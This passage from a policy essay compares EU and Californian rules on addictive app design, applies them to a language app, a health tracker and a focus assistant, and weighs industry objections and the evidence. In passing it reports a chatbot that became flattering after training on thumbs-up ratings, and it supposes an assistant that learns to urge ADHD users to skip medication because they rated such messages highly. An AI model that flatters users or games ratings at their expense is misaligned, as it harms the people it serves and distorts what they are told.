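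A newer Californian law goes further by banning personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*. Google, Meta and TikTok have challenged the law in court, and Calvert (2026) argues in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* that judges should block it.

### Three apps under these rules

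The table shows how the rules would probably apply if companies sold a language app rewarded for return visits, a health app rewarded for being opened, and a focus assistant rewarded for ratings.

| Rule | What it depends on | Language app | Health app | Focus assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act (proposal) | Features, likely effects and some training signals | Probably outside | Outside | Outside, unless it is a general chatbot or companion |
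| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | Features and effects | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Digital Services Act | Mainly effects | Outside, unless it hosts users' posts | Outside | Outside |
| AI Act | Technique or vulnerability, plus harm | Harm unlikely | Harm unlikely | Harm possible |
| SB 976 | Features and hours | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The language app's features match the KIDS Act proposal's descriptions most closely. If it warns a 14-year-old at ten at night that her 90-day streak is about to end, it is pressing her to return or lose a benefit. But Article 9 applies to social media and video platforms, and an app like Duolingo is mainly neither. Other parts of the proposal could apply if the app added a tutor character that chats with her every evening and tells her it missed her, because the character would start to resemble an AI companion. The Digital Fairness Act would cover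 the app in any case. Since the streak warning is true, a complaint would have to show that it is manipulative or addictive rather than misleading.

The health app is likely to pass every test. Its messages are honest, it has no feed, and few people open a salt tracker compulsively. A version run by a university for research might not count as a business. The app could pass even if its notifications do no good, because the rules limit how an app can get people to open it but don't require that opening it improve anyone's diet.

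The focus assistant is the hardest case because it learns from ratings. Article 10 of the KIDS Act favours explicit feedback like this over clicks, yet thumbs-up ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter users in April 2025. Asking Dana which goals she has would be closer to what KGI recommends than asking whether she liked the last message. The AI Act's ban on exploiting disability could apply if the assistant learned to encourage users with ADHD to skip medication because they rated such messages highly, but almost certainly not if it only recommended playlists that made them lose an hour of work.

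### The dispute over addictive design

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, published *Addictive online design* (2026) on the same day as the Digital Fairness Act proposal. The report covers the business model behind such design, its psychological mechanisms, the risks to wellbeing and the effectiveness of policies, including gaps and points of debate. It describes addictive design as aimed at capturing attention and maximising engagement. Taken literally, this definition by objective would include the salt app's bandit. The draft laws' emphasis on compulsive or excessive use is a better way to exclude harmless cases.

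The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-friendly think tank, rejects the whole category of addictive design. In a statement by Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. Grady suggests that books and television might also be addictive by the Commission's definition.

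Grady is right about the diagnosis, since the World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder but has no equivalent for social media. "Addictive" is therefore a misleading name for a legal category that would include many people with no disorder. But a consumer law can be justified without a diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that many people use these apps more than they want to, even though cutting back did little for their mood.

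The evidence about individual features is weaker. That experiment tested whole apps, so it can't show how much of the overuse comes from notifications or autoplay. A limit on notifications may spare people interruptions without reducing their use, as in Facebook's year-long test. Companion apps' farewell messages are a clearer target because experiments have measured their effect directly. Most of this research involved adults, but the strictest rules protect children, who may respond differently.

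The comparison with books is incomplete because learning software, unlike a novel, can adapt to each user and send a message when that user finds it hardest to refuse. But Grady has a point that the word "excessive" needs a standard, and users' own limits could provide one. Suppose two 16-year-olds each spend an hour a day on a video app. When asked on a quiet morning, one chooses a limit of an hour and the other chooses 20 minutes. A regulator who counted only minutes would treat them alike, although the second spends 40 minutes a day more than she wants to. If a new notification policy widened the gap between actual use and chosen limits across thousands of users, compared with a randomly chosen group without the policy, the regulator would have evidence of harm without having to call anyone an addict.
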